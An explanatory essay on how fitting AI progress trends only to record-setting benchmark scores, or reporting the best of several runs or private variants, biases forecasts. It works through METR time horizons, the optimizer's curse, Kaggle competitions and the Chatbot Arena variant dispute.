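# Bias from fitting AI progress trends only to record-setting scores

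## How a trend line is drawn through the best models

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a chart that plots models' scores on a test against their release dates, with a line drawn through the best models. Forecasters extend the line to a score they care about and read off the date. The state of the art (SOTA) on a given date is the highest score anyone has reported on the test by then. Models at or near the SOTA make up the frontier, and the line through them is a frontier trend.

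Every score on such a chart partly reflects luck. A model can come out on top because it is more capable than its rivals or because the test happened to suit it. Keeping only the top scores favors lucky results, so those scores tend to be too high. It is harder to tell whether the trend line through them is also too steep, but this matters more because a long forecast depends mostly on the line's slope.

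### From test scores to a date

The best-known frontier trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave models 170 software and research tasks. For most of these tasks they had also timed skilled people, so they knew roughly how long each one takes a human. From a model's successes and failures they computed its time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The computation fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results:

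p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value h is the horizon, the task length at which p equals one half, because the bracket equals zero when t = h. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

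Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models and 4 near-frontier ones, and fitted their trend to the frontier models. They regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date, finding the straight line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points. A straight line on a logarithmic axis is exponential growth, so its slope gives the horizon's doubling time, which was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. They then extended the line to 167 hours, about a month of human work, which it reaches in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

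That date is now outdated as a forecast. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in the calculation in March 2026 and considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, according to its page of running estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method still consists of scoring the models, keeping some of them, fitting a line and extending it.

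Extending the trend line into the future is also difficult for a reason unrelated to luck in the scores. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four differently shaped curves that fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The research organisation Epoch AI instead plots its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the vertical axis, a single score per model estimated from 41 benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, since weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%. But because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, Epoch AI can place easy and hard tests on one scale. Under its formula, a model with capability C should score σ(α · (C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. METR's formula is nearly the same, but METR gets the difficulty of a task from human working time, whereas Epoch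 AI estimates difficulties, slopes and capabilities together from the models' scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval around its estimate. The fit through the frontier is again a straight line, which rises 14 points a year from September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, also based its trend on the models that push the state of the art and projected it forward as what it called a naive forecast.

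### Why most models stay off the line

Forecasters usually have a good reason for leaving out most of the data, though it may look suspicious. Kwa and colleagues wanted to know when AI might produce large economic value or become capable of catastrophic actions, and one sufficiently capable system could be enough for a catastrophe. The average model is relevant to a different question, and the average also depends on which models companies happen to release. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 together with two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and Epoch's table lists their scores as 150, 145.9 and 141.1. If OpenAI had released four more small models that day, the average would have dropped without anyone losing access to a model.

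Forecasters can legitimately drop weak models, but it matters how they identify them. If they select models using the same noisy scores they then use to fit the trend line, any luck that helped a model qualify also inflates its data point.

### Scores, noise and records

Some vocabulary makes this easier to state. The true score is the score a model would get if someone could measure it without random error, for instance by averaging over an endless supply of similar tasks and repeated attempts. The measured score is what the test returns. The difference between them is noise:

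measured score = true score + noise

Noise in this sense is as often positive as negative, or at least averages out to zero for any one model. A record is a measured score higher than every earlier score in the series, and the first score counts as a record too. The running maximum is the highest score so far. On a chart, it steps up at each record and stays flat in between.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, draw the same distinction for public leaderboards. A leaderboard score is an average over a limited number of tasks, and each model's average, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate of its true mean. The bias appears when someone selects the highest average. Their main case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks. Its top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 percentage points, which is how much Xu and colleagues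 estimate luck inflates the leading score in their snapshot. Those 7 rises may still reflect real improvements, but their size is only weak evidence of that.

### Three acts of selection

Selection can affect a frontier trend when researchers choose which models to measure, keep only the models that set records, or report the best of several runs. These choices have different effects, though they are easily lumped together as cherry-picking.

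Evaluators choose which models to measure before they have any scores. When METR moved to its larger task set, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed heavy changes to the software around them, and others had been so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the trend. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, goes further, claiming that METR adds a model only when it thinks the model is likely to push the frontier. METR describes looser criteria, saying that it gives priority to evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI and sometimes measures a model for a research question or out of curiosity.

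Record-setting models can be selected only after their scores are known. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extends the method to nine other benchmarks, uses this rule explicitly, fitting the trend line only to models with a "horizon higher than any previous horizon". Epoch's table likewise separates record-setting models from other releases, and labels 13 reasoning models from September 2024 onwards as SOTA. A similar method fits a curve to the running maximum, which is the highest score achieved by each date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) does this for each of its benchmarks under the name "frontier envelope". The two methods weight the data differently. A lucky score counts once in a fit to the records, but in a fit to the running maximum it counts again at every later date until another model beats it.

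A single point on the chart can itself be the best of several runs, because a developer may try a model with several prompts or settings and publish only the best benchmark result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared such winning scores with reference values from repeated simulation, using 11 open-weight models, and found that the winning scores were consistently too high. METR mostly avoids this problem by running each task six times (eight in the original paper) and using all the runs. It does adapt the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, to each model. But it does this on a small development set of tasks and then scores the model on a separate, larger set, so a scaffold's lucky results on the development tasks don't raise the final score.

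The same logic explains why choosing a model because one expects it to be strong differs from choosing it because it scored high. Suppose METR measures a model because its developer spent a great deal of computing power on it. The spending tells METR something about the true score, but nothing about whether the coming test will go well or badly by chance. Among models that METR picks this way, the noise still averages zero:

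E[noise | the model looked strong beforehand] = 0

Now suppose an analyst keeps the model because its measured score beat the previous record. There are two ways over that bar, ability and luck, and a model with bad luck is more likely to fall short and leave the data. Among the models that remain, the noise averages more than zero:

E[noise | the score beat the record] > 0

The expected measurement error is zero only if METR's expectation of a model's performance doesn't depend on the same noise. If METR became interested in a model because of a high published score on some of the tasks in METR's suite, a lucky result on those tasks could both attract METR's interest and raise the measured score. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so there is little opportunity for this. The expected error would also not be zero if METR measured many models and published only the flattering results, but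 its stated policy is to publish any estimate for a public model that it can stand behind.

Choosing models by their expected performance can miss a good one. In spring 2026, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5, whose Pro version set an ECI record that April. Such a gap leaves out information about the frontier, but it does not favour lucky scores.

### Level bias and slope bias

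To illustrate the effect of selecting models by score, suppose five developers each release a model, three months apart. All five models have a true score of 50, and their measured scores differ only by chance.

| Release | True score | Measured score | Record? | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 48 | yes | 48 |
| April | 50 | 52 | yes | 52 |
| July | 50 | 49 | no | 52 |
| October | 50 | 54 | yes | 54 |
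| January | 50 | 47 | no | 54 |

A regression through all five measured scores correctly gives a flat line at 50. A regression through only the three records gives a rise of about 7.4 points a year. If extended, this line reaches a score of 70 a little under three years after the first release, even though the models are not improving. Fitting the running maximum at all five dates gives a smaller but still false rise of 5.6 points a year.

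If the 54 had come first, there would have been no second record and no apparent progress. But with five equally able models and no ties, the highest score comes first only one time in five. In the other four cases the records rise, and they cannot fall whatever the order.

This error in the fitted rate of progress is slope bias. The same five scores can also produce level bias, which raises the whole line by a constant amount. Suppose all five models come out on one day and five new ones follow each year, each 10 points more able than last year's, with the same spread of luck. An analyst who keeps only the best score from each year gets 54, 64 and 74, while the true scores are 50, 60 and 70. The fitted rate of 10 points a year is correct, but the line is 4 points too high, so the predicted date for any threshold, near or far, is about five months too early.

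Real trends lie between these two cases, because models improve and their scores are noisy. How much record selection tilts a line depends on the drift, which is the true improvement from one candidate model to the next relative to the noise.

A forecast is more sensitive to an error in the doubling time than to an equal error in one model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues work through the example of o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings away, so at 218 days per doubling it arrives 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each error is. Luck in the scores could plausibly put a single horizon off by a factor of two, but it would take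 far more luck to make a six-year trend look twice as fast as it is.

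## Why the highest of many noisy scores is too high

When several models take the same test on the same day and an analyst keeps only the highest score, the noise in that score is positive on average whenever luck can change which model wins. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. The best model is the one with the highest true score, and the winner is the one with the highest measured score. The winner's measured score is therefore at least as high as the best model's measured score, which is correct on average. So the winning score is, on average, at least as high as the best model's true score. Since the winner's own true score can't be higher than the best model's, the winning score overstates it by at least as much on average.

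Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper's typical case is a company that estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project will on average be worth less than the company expected. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the choice itself may be good even though its estimated value is too high. He and two colleagues reached a similar result independently in 2007. Economists had already described the same idea in auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. A firm that wins a contract by bidding lowest has probably underestimated its costs. Smith and Winkler cite a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell.

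### How large the excess is

We can calculate the bias if we assume that m candidates all have the same true score and that their noise is independent and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s. About two-thirds of the measured scores then fall within s of the true score.

With two candidates, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. That average is unbiased, so on average the higher score is too high by half the expected distance. The difference between two independent noises has a standard deviation of √2 · s, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected distance is therefore 2s/√π, and the bias is half of that, s/√π, or about 0.56 s.

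With more candidates, the highest noise stays below a level of x standard deviations only if every candidate's noise does. That happens with probability Φ(x)^m, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single one stays below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest noise, and averaging over that density gives the expected excess:

expected excess = s · c(m), where c(m) = ∫ x · m · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

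Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. According to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019), c(m) seems to have no known closed form for general m, so people integrate numerically. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of m normal draws. The normal curve is symmetric, so c(m) is half that distance. For m = 1,000, which is beyond the table, an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24.

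| Candidates (m) | c(m) | √(2 ln m) | √(2 ln m) with the next term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 |

The third column is a common rule of thumb that can be roughly derived from the normal distribution. The chance that a normally distributed noise value exceeds x standard deviations falls approximately as exp(−x²/2), so about m · exp(−x²/2) of m candidates exceed x. The highest should lie near the level that only one candidate exceeds. Setting m · exp(−x²/2) equal to 1 gives x = √(2 ln m).

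The excess is at most s · √(2 ln m), even if the candidates' errors are correlated. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) contains a short proof, which starts by computing exp(δ · noise) for every candidate, where δ is any positive number. The largest of these values can't exceed their sum, and each averages exp(δ²s²/2). Because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, taking logarithms and dividing by δ shows that the expected highest noise is at most (ln m)/δ + δs²/2. This bound is tightest at δ = √(2 ln m)/s, where it equals s · √(2 ln m).

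For realistic numbers of candidates this ceiling is well above the true value. The chance of a large normal noise is smaller than exp(−x²/2), and the difference disappears only very slowly as m grows. The mathematical paper *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the next term, which one subtracts from √(2 ln m):

(ln ln m + ln 4π − 2γ) / √(8 ln m), with γ ≈ 0.577

This brings the rule close to the exact value by m = 100, as the last column shows.

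The excess grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so an analyst doesn't need to know that number precisely. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the excess, which is roughly the effect of doubling the noise.

### A thousand classifiers on one test

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, which they last revised in September 2026, worked out the bias for machine-learning competitions. In these, hundreds or thousands of teams submit classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and the organisers score them all on one hidden test set. The score is usually accuracy, the share of items that a classifier gets right. Let P be the chance that one classifier reaches a given score by luck or ability. If m equally able classifiers make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches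 it is

1 − (1 − P)^m

In an imaginary competition to predict the flips of a fair coin, every entry has a true accuracy of 50%. Over 20 flips, a single entry has a 0.02% chance of getting 18 or more right (at least 90% accuracy). With 1,000 entries, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. Someone who saw only the top score could conclude that a team had learned to predict coin flips. This can happen even if nobody cheated or tuned an entry to the test.

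In their main case, 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 3,000 items. The expected best score is 91.73%. The normal formula gives nearly the same answer. The standard deviation of one classifier's score is

s = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 3,000) = 0.0055

or 0.55 percentage points. Multiplying by 3.24 gives an excess of 1.78 points and an expected best score of 91.78%. The remaining 0.05 points come from the shape of the noise. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has more room to fall below its average than to rise above it, so very high scores are slightly rarer than the symmetric normal curve implies.

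An excess of 1.7 points is large compared with the differences that such tests can detect. Møllersen and Holsbø imagine a new team whose classifier is significantly better than the other 1,000. They set its true accuracy at about 91%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around 90%. The record it has to beat is probably near 91.7%, so it succeeds only about one time in ten. The other nine times, it ranks below a worse classifier that was lucky, and readers of the leaderboard will probably conclude that the new method failed.

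The improvement is large enough to show up in a fair comparison between the new classifier and a typical old one, but the leaderboard compares one new score with the luckiest of a thousand old scores.

### What makes the excess smaller

Real competitors differ in ability, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated both departures from the simple model, keeping the best true accuracy at 90%:

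| True accuracies | Errors | Expected best score | Standard deviation of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 90% | independent | 91.7% | 0.18 points |
| spread from 87.5% to 90% | independent | 91.3% | 0.21 points |
| all 90% | correlated | 91.4% | 0.35 points |
| spread from 87.5% to 90% | correlated | 91.0% | 0.36 points |

Differences in ability reduce the bias because weak classifiers are unlikely to get the highest score. A classifier with a true accuracy of 87.5% would need about four standard deviations of luck just to score 90%. But the reduction here is modest, because with 1,000 classifiers spread evenly over 2.5 points, more than 200 are within one standard deviation of the best.

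de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that differences in ability can never increase the excess over the best true score. They get there by following a test item by item. For equally able models, they ask how much the expected top score rises if one picks the leader after the next item instead of before it. The total of these small gains is the bias. The gain is greatest when all the models are tied, and it is zero when the leader is so far ahead that no single item can change who leads. On a test with only right and wrong answers, a lead of one answer is enough for that. So the bias builds up only on items that arrive while two or more models share the lead.

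Correlated errors reduce the bias for a different reason. Suppose two equally able models each have an even chance of scoring 2 points too high or 2 points too low. If their errors are independent, the top score is 2 points too high three times in four and 2 points too low one time in four, so it averages 1 point too high. If their errors are always the same, the top score is too high as often as it is too low, so its average error is zero.

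Most cases fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, selection can work only on the part of the noise that differs between them, and the excess becomes

s · √(1 − ρ) · c(m)

Møllersen and Holsbø took their correlation from earlier work on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, in which pairs of leading models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. That implies ρ = 0.36. The formula then gives an excess of 0.55 × 0.8 × 3.24, or 1.4 points, which matches their simulation. The luck that the models share still moves all their scores up or down together, so the best score varies about twice as much from one test to another as it would without correlation. The upper end of its 95% range is about 92.1% with or without correlation.

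Organisers can also reduce the excess by making the test longer. The noise s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, and so is the excess. In the main case, a test of 1,000 items would inflate the best score by about 3 points, and one of 12,000 items by about 0.9. Cutting the field from 1,000 classifiers to 10 would help about as much as making the test four times longer, leaving an excess of about 0.8 points on the original 3,000 items.

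### Three competitions

In real competitions nobody knows the true accuracies, so researchers have to infer them from the scores. Møllersen and Holsbø tried this on three competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests.

The first competition, from 2024, asked teams to predict people's obesity category from a synthetic dataset. There were 13,840 test items, 3,558 teams did better than chance, and the best accuracy was 91.16%. The 95% interval around that score, from 90.67% to 91.62%, also contained the scores of more than 900 other teams, which is already a reason to doubt it. Møllersen and Holsbø treated every team's measured score as its true accuracy and simulated the competition again. The simulated winner scored 91.59% on average, well above the real winner. If the measured scores were the true accuracies, the real top score should have been higher, so noise must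 have spread the measured scores more widely than the true accuracies. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best true accuracy was about 90.6%, and over a thousand teams had scored above that on the leaderboard.

In the second competition, teams classified about 15,000 test photographs of cassava leaves by disease. The winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%, a gap of nearly four times the standard deviation of the noise in one team's score. No other team's score fell within the winner's 95% interval. This time, when Møllersen and Holsbø ran the same simulation, the expected top score equaled the real one, so they made no correction. Luck in the choice of test images can't explain the lead. Participants have proposed other explanations, but the simulation can't distinguish between them.

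The largest correction was for a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The competition scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The winner scored 0.949, but Møllersen and Holsbø estimated that the best true AUC was just under 0.90. Well over half the entries had measured scores above that estimate.

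The bias was so large because the test set had few melanomas. Fewer than 2% of its 7,687 images showed the disease, and the AUC depends heavily on how those few are ranked. In a simulation with the same imbalance (51 melanomas in 3,000 images), the best of 1,000 independent classifiers with a true AUC of 0.90 scored about 0.956 on average. That excess of about 0.056 is more than three times the excess in the accuracy example, which had the same number of classifiers and test images. The melanoma estimate assumes independent errors. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that this overstates the bias, since the teams shared training data and often started from similar models, and they don't dispute that the winning team deserved its rank.

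### Fewer rivals at the frontier

Few frontier models are candidates for the same record, because only models released close together qualify. Kwa and colleagues fitted METR's original trend to 12 frontier models released over about six years. The size of the bias depends on how many candidates have true scores within about one or two standard deviations of the best, which may be two or three for a frontier test.

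In the 2007 correction to their article, Smith and Winkler give three candidates evenly spaced true scores and vary the gap between neighbours. All gaps and excesses below are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap between neighbours | Excess over the best true score | Excess over the winner's own true score | Chance that the best candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
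| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction was necessary because the original article printed the second column's numbers in place of the third's. The larger of the two excesses is the one to use for judging how good the record-holder is, because a model that isn't the best sometimes gets the top score. The smaller is better for a frontier trend, which is meant to follow the best capability available at each date. With gaps of one standard deviation, the smaller excess is only 0.22 s, compared with 3.24 s for a thousand equal classifiers.

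But s can be much larger on a frontier test. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score of a model that solves 80% has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 0.24 points for the leading team in the obesity competition. With three equally able models and independent errors, the top score would be about 1.5 points too high, nearly as much as with the thousand classifiers in Møllersen and Holsbø's main case. If the models' true scores were one standard deviation apart, the excess would be about 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues estimated an excess of 0.9 points for the leading score on this benchmark, which is between these two figures.

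There can be more candidates than released models, because developers may have tried private variants or repeated runs. But language models that learn from similar data probably share many of their mistakes, which reduces the excess in the highest score. If the noise and the number of close rivals stay about the same from year to year, so does the excess, and the result is level bias.

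## Reporting the best of several runs or variants

A single developer that tests several times and publishes only its best result can inflate its score as much as selecting the top score among many rivals would. If the k attempts have the same true score and independent noise with standard deviation s, the formula for equally able candidates applies, and the published score is too high by s · c(k) on average, or 1.54 s for ten attempts.

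One experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* compared two systems with the same true performance but different numbers of attempts. Reporting the best of 3 attempts inflated a score by 1.5 percentage points, and reporting the best of 50 inflated it by 4.0. The second increase is 2.7 times the first, matching the ratio of c(50) to c(3).

### What changes between attempts

How much of the gain is luck depends on what the developer repeats. In the simplest case, the developer runs the same model on the same test several times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each run produces somewhat different answers. Because the model doesn't change between runs, the whole gain from picking the best one is luck.

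Developers may also pick the best of several random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random-number generator. Changing the evaluation seed simply repeats the run, but changing the training seed produces a different model, which may be slightly better or worse. If the developer releases the best-scoring model, users get whatever part of its lead is real. Claims about the training method are still inflated, because others who use it can expect only an average result.

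Developers make private variants different on purpose. They might train a model on several mixtures of data, or with several settings, and test every version before choosing one to release. The versions' true scores can then be far apart, so much of the winner's lead may be real.

Some systems generate many answers to each question and then select one, for instance by majority vote. If users get the same selection step, the resulting gain in score is a real capability. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this sampling inside a system from rerunning the whole system. A system that votes internally can still have lucky runs. Of the ten reasoning strategies the paper compared, the one that votes over several sampled answers varied most from run to run, relative to the differences between strategies.

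Choosing the best answer for each task can raise a score far more than choosing the best whole run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model DeepSWE-Preview ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one of the two scaffolds they tried, it solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The best of five runs would therefore score about 36.1%. But five attempts at each task would include at least one success on an average of 52.9% of tasks. That is the most a system could score by choosing one of five attempts per task, and it would have to pick a successful attempt whenever there was one. The benchmark uses automated tests to identify successful attempts, and a user with a new problem may not have such tests.

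### How much scores vary from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how random the choice of words is. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't reduce the variation. Tiny numerical differences in the computation still changed some words, often within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then reached a different solution.

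At these noise levels, the best of ten runs would be 1.1 to 2.8 points too high on average. In 2025, new records on the same benchmark raised the top score by a median of 0.8 points, according to Xu and colleagues. In one setup, Devstral 2, the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. Reporting the best of three such runs would add 0.9 points on average, slightly more than a typical new record adds. The leading models solve more of the tasks and may vary less from run to run.

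These standard deviations are smaller than those from a simple coin-flip calculation, which gives 2.2 points for a model that solves 63.5% of 500 tasks. The coin-flip figure is larger because it includes luck in which tasks the test contains. All runs of one model face the same tasks, so that luck doesn't add to the gain from picking the best run.

Small tests are much noisier. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 evaluation seeds each on three sets of mathematics problems. Of these sets, AMC'23 has only 40 problems and AIME'24 has only 30, so one more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 points.

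Hochlehnert and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably a gap between high and low runs, because a score on 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points if the answers vary independently. But even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs would be nearly 8 points too high. They found that the gains other researchers had claimed for several training methods fell entirely within the run-to-run variation of the original model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

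The same model's score on AIME'24 also varied with hardware, by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. A developer who tried several clusters and reported the best result would also benefit from this variation.

Averaging the runs instead of reporting the best one avoids the bias and reduces the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs, which cuts the standard deviation to about a third of a single run's. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its reasoning models, while the developers of LIMO, another model in the comparison, used one.

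Scores vary by an intermediate amount on tests of intermediate size. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1 to 3 points over five runs of a 200-task benchmark, for an 8-billion-parameter model and two fine-tuned versions of it. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one agent attempted the same office-software task three times from the same starting state, and its scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of a possible 1. Most of this variation averages out over many tasks.

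Some benchmarks give stable scores. *DERELAB* (2026) tested eight models on 20 randomly drawn versions of its logical reasoning benchmark and found that about 95% of the variance in the results came from lasting differences between models and test conditions. Large differences in score are therefore trustworthy. The 95% figure is weaker evidence about models with similar scores, because it is high whenever some models score much higher than others or some conditions are much harder.

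The results of Potatmitis and colleagues are more informative about close rivals. They ran every combination of system and task 30 times. On a question-answering test called HotpotQA, the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. If both strategies' scores have normally distributed noise of the same size, their true scores are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. The best of four runs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the true score, so the developer of the weaker strategy could almost close the gap by reporting only that run.

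The evidence on training seeds is mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and found a standard deviation across three seeds of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and between 0.7 and 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same data and settings, and found that changing the seed made more difference than any change to the data or the training recipe. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the noise is normal, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate. Some of the measured difference between seeds also comes from evaluation noise rather than from differences between the trained models.

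### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing among private variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a rating for each model, in units often called Elo points after the chess rating system. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their matchups, and one rated 12 points above should win 52%.

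In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used LMArena before releasing a model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, they collected battles and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. LMArena published scores only for models that the developers made public. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

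Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain by reporting only the best of several variants. They drew the variants' scores from a distribution centred on 1,200 and kept the highest. In the first version of their graph, testing 20 variants raised the score by about 100 points. In a revised version, it raises the score by about 50, although a summary box still gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants.

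LMArena rejected the result. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, described a simulation that submitted the same model many times and found negligible differences after 50 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena also argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find a truly better variant, and that fresh votes remove any luck in the winner's score.

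The two simulations' results differ so much mainly because Singh and colleagues used variants of different quality, whereas LMArena used identical ones. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 54 points. The revised gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27.

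Sampling error alone is much smaller. An appendix by Singh and colleagues derives it for evenly matched models. After n votes, the logarithm of a model's odds of winning has a standard error of 2/√n. One Arena point equals (ln 10)/400 on that logarithmic scale, so the standard error in points is

s = (2/√n) · (400/ln 10) ≈ 347/√n

With 3,000 votes, s is 6.3 points, so the best of 20 identical variants would score about 12 points too high, and the best of 50 about 14, close to LMArena's 11. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for 50 identical variants because they replace c(k) with an upper bound, √(2 ln k). Their estimate of the excess is therefore proportional to √(ln k / n).

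If the variants differ, some of the winner's lead is real. Let t be the standard deviation of their true scores. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and the winner's expected gain over an average variant is

gain = √(t² + s²) · c(k)

If true differences and noise are normally distributed, with variances t² and s² respectively, noise accounts for a share s²/(t² + s²) of the gain.

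| True spread between variants (t) | Variants (k) | Expected gain | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 12 points | 12 points |
| 0 points | 50 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 20 points | 50 | 47 points | 4 points |
| 26 points | 20 | 50 points | 3 points |
| 53 points | 20 | 100 points | 1 point |

If the original simulation was right about the variants, almost all of the 100 points would be a real advantage, because luck adds 12 points only when the variants are identical.

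The remaining dispute is partly over the word "bias". Singh and colleagues apply it to the whole gain from choosing the best of several variants, since a developer that submits many private variants can overtake a developer that has better models on average but submits only one. LMArena applies it only to the part of the gain that comes from luck. LMArena's definition is more useful for a frontier trend, because the trend should follow the best model available, however the developer found it.

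This assumes that the developer releases the winning variant, which Singh and colleagues point out is not guaranteed. A variant may also be better at winning votes without being more capable in other ways. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model rather than human votes as the judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the real Arena.

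Neither simulation shows how much real variants differ, and there is little direct evidence. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the Arena's leaderboard for image questions. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with published margins of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. LMArena is right that this is ordinary noise, but it was enough to put four other models between the two copies.

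Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Noise alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably at least partly real. Taken at face value, it suggests a true spread of about 30 points, close to the value assumed in the revised simulation. But this is only one pair, and Singh and colleagues chose the two variants deliberately.

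New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on the winner's rating. A rating that pools old and new votes is roughly a weighted average of the ratings from each set, and the new votes are unbiased. If the winner of 20 identical variants starts 12 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the excess to about 6 points. Reducing it to about 1 point takes 27,000 new votes in total.

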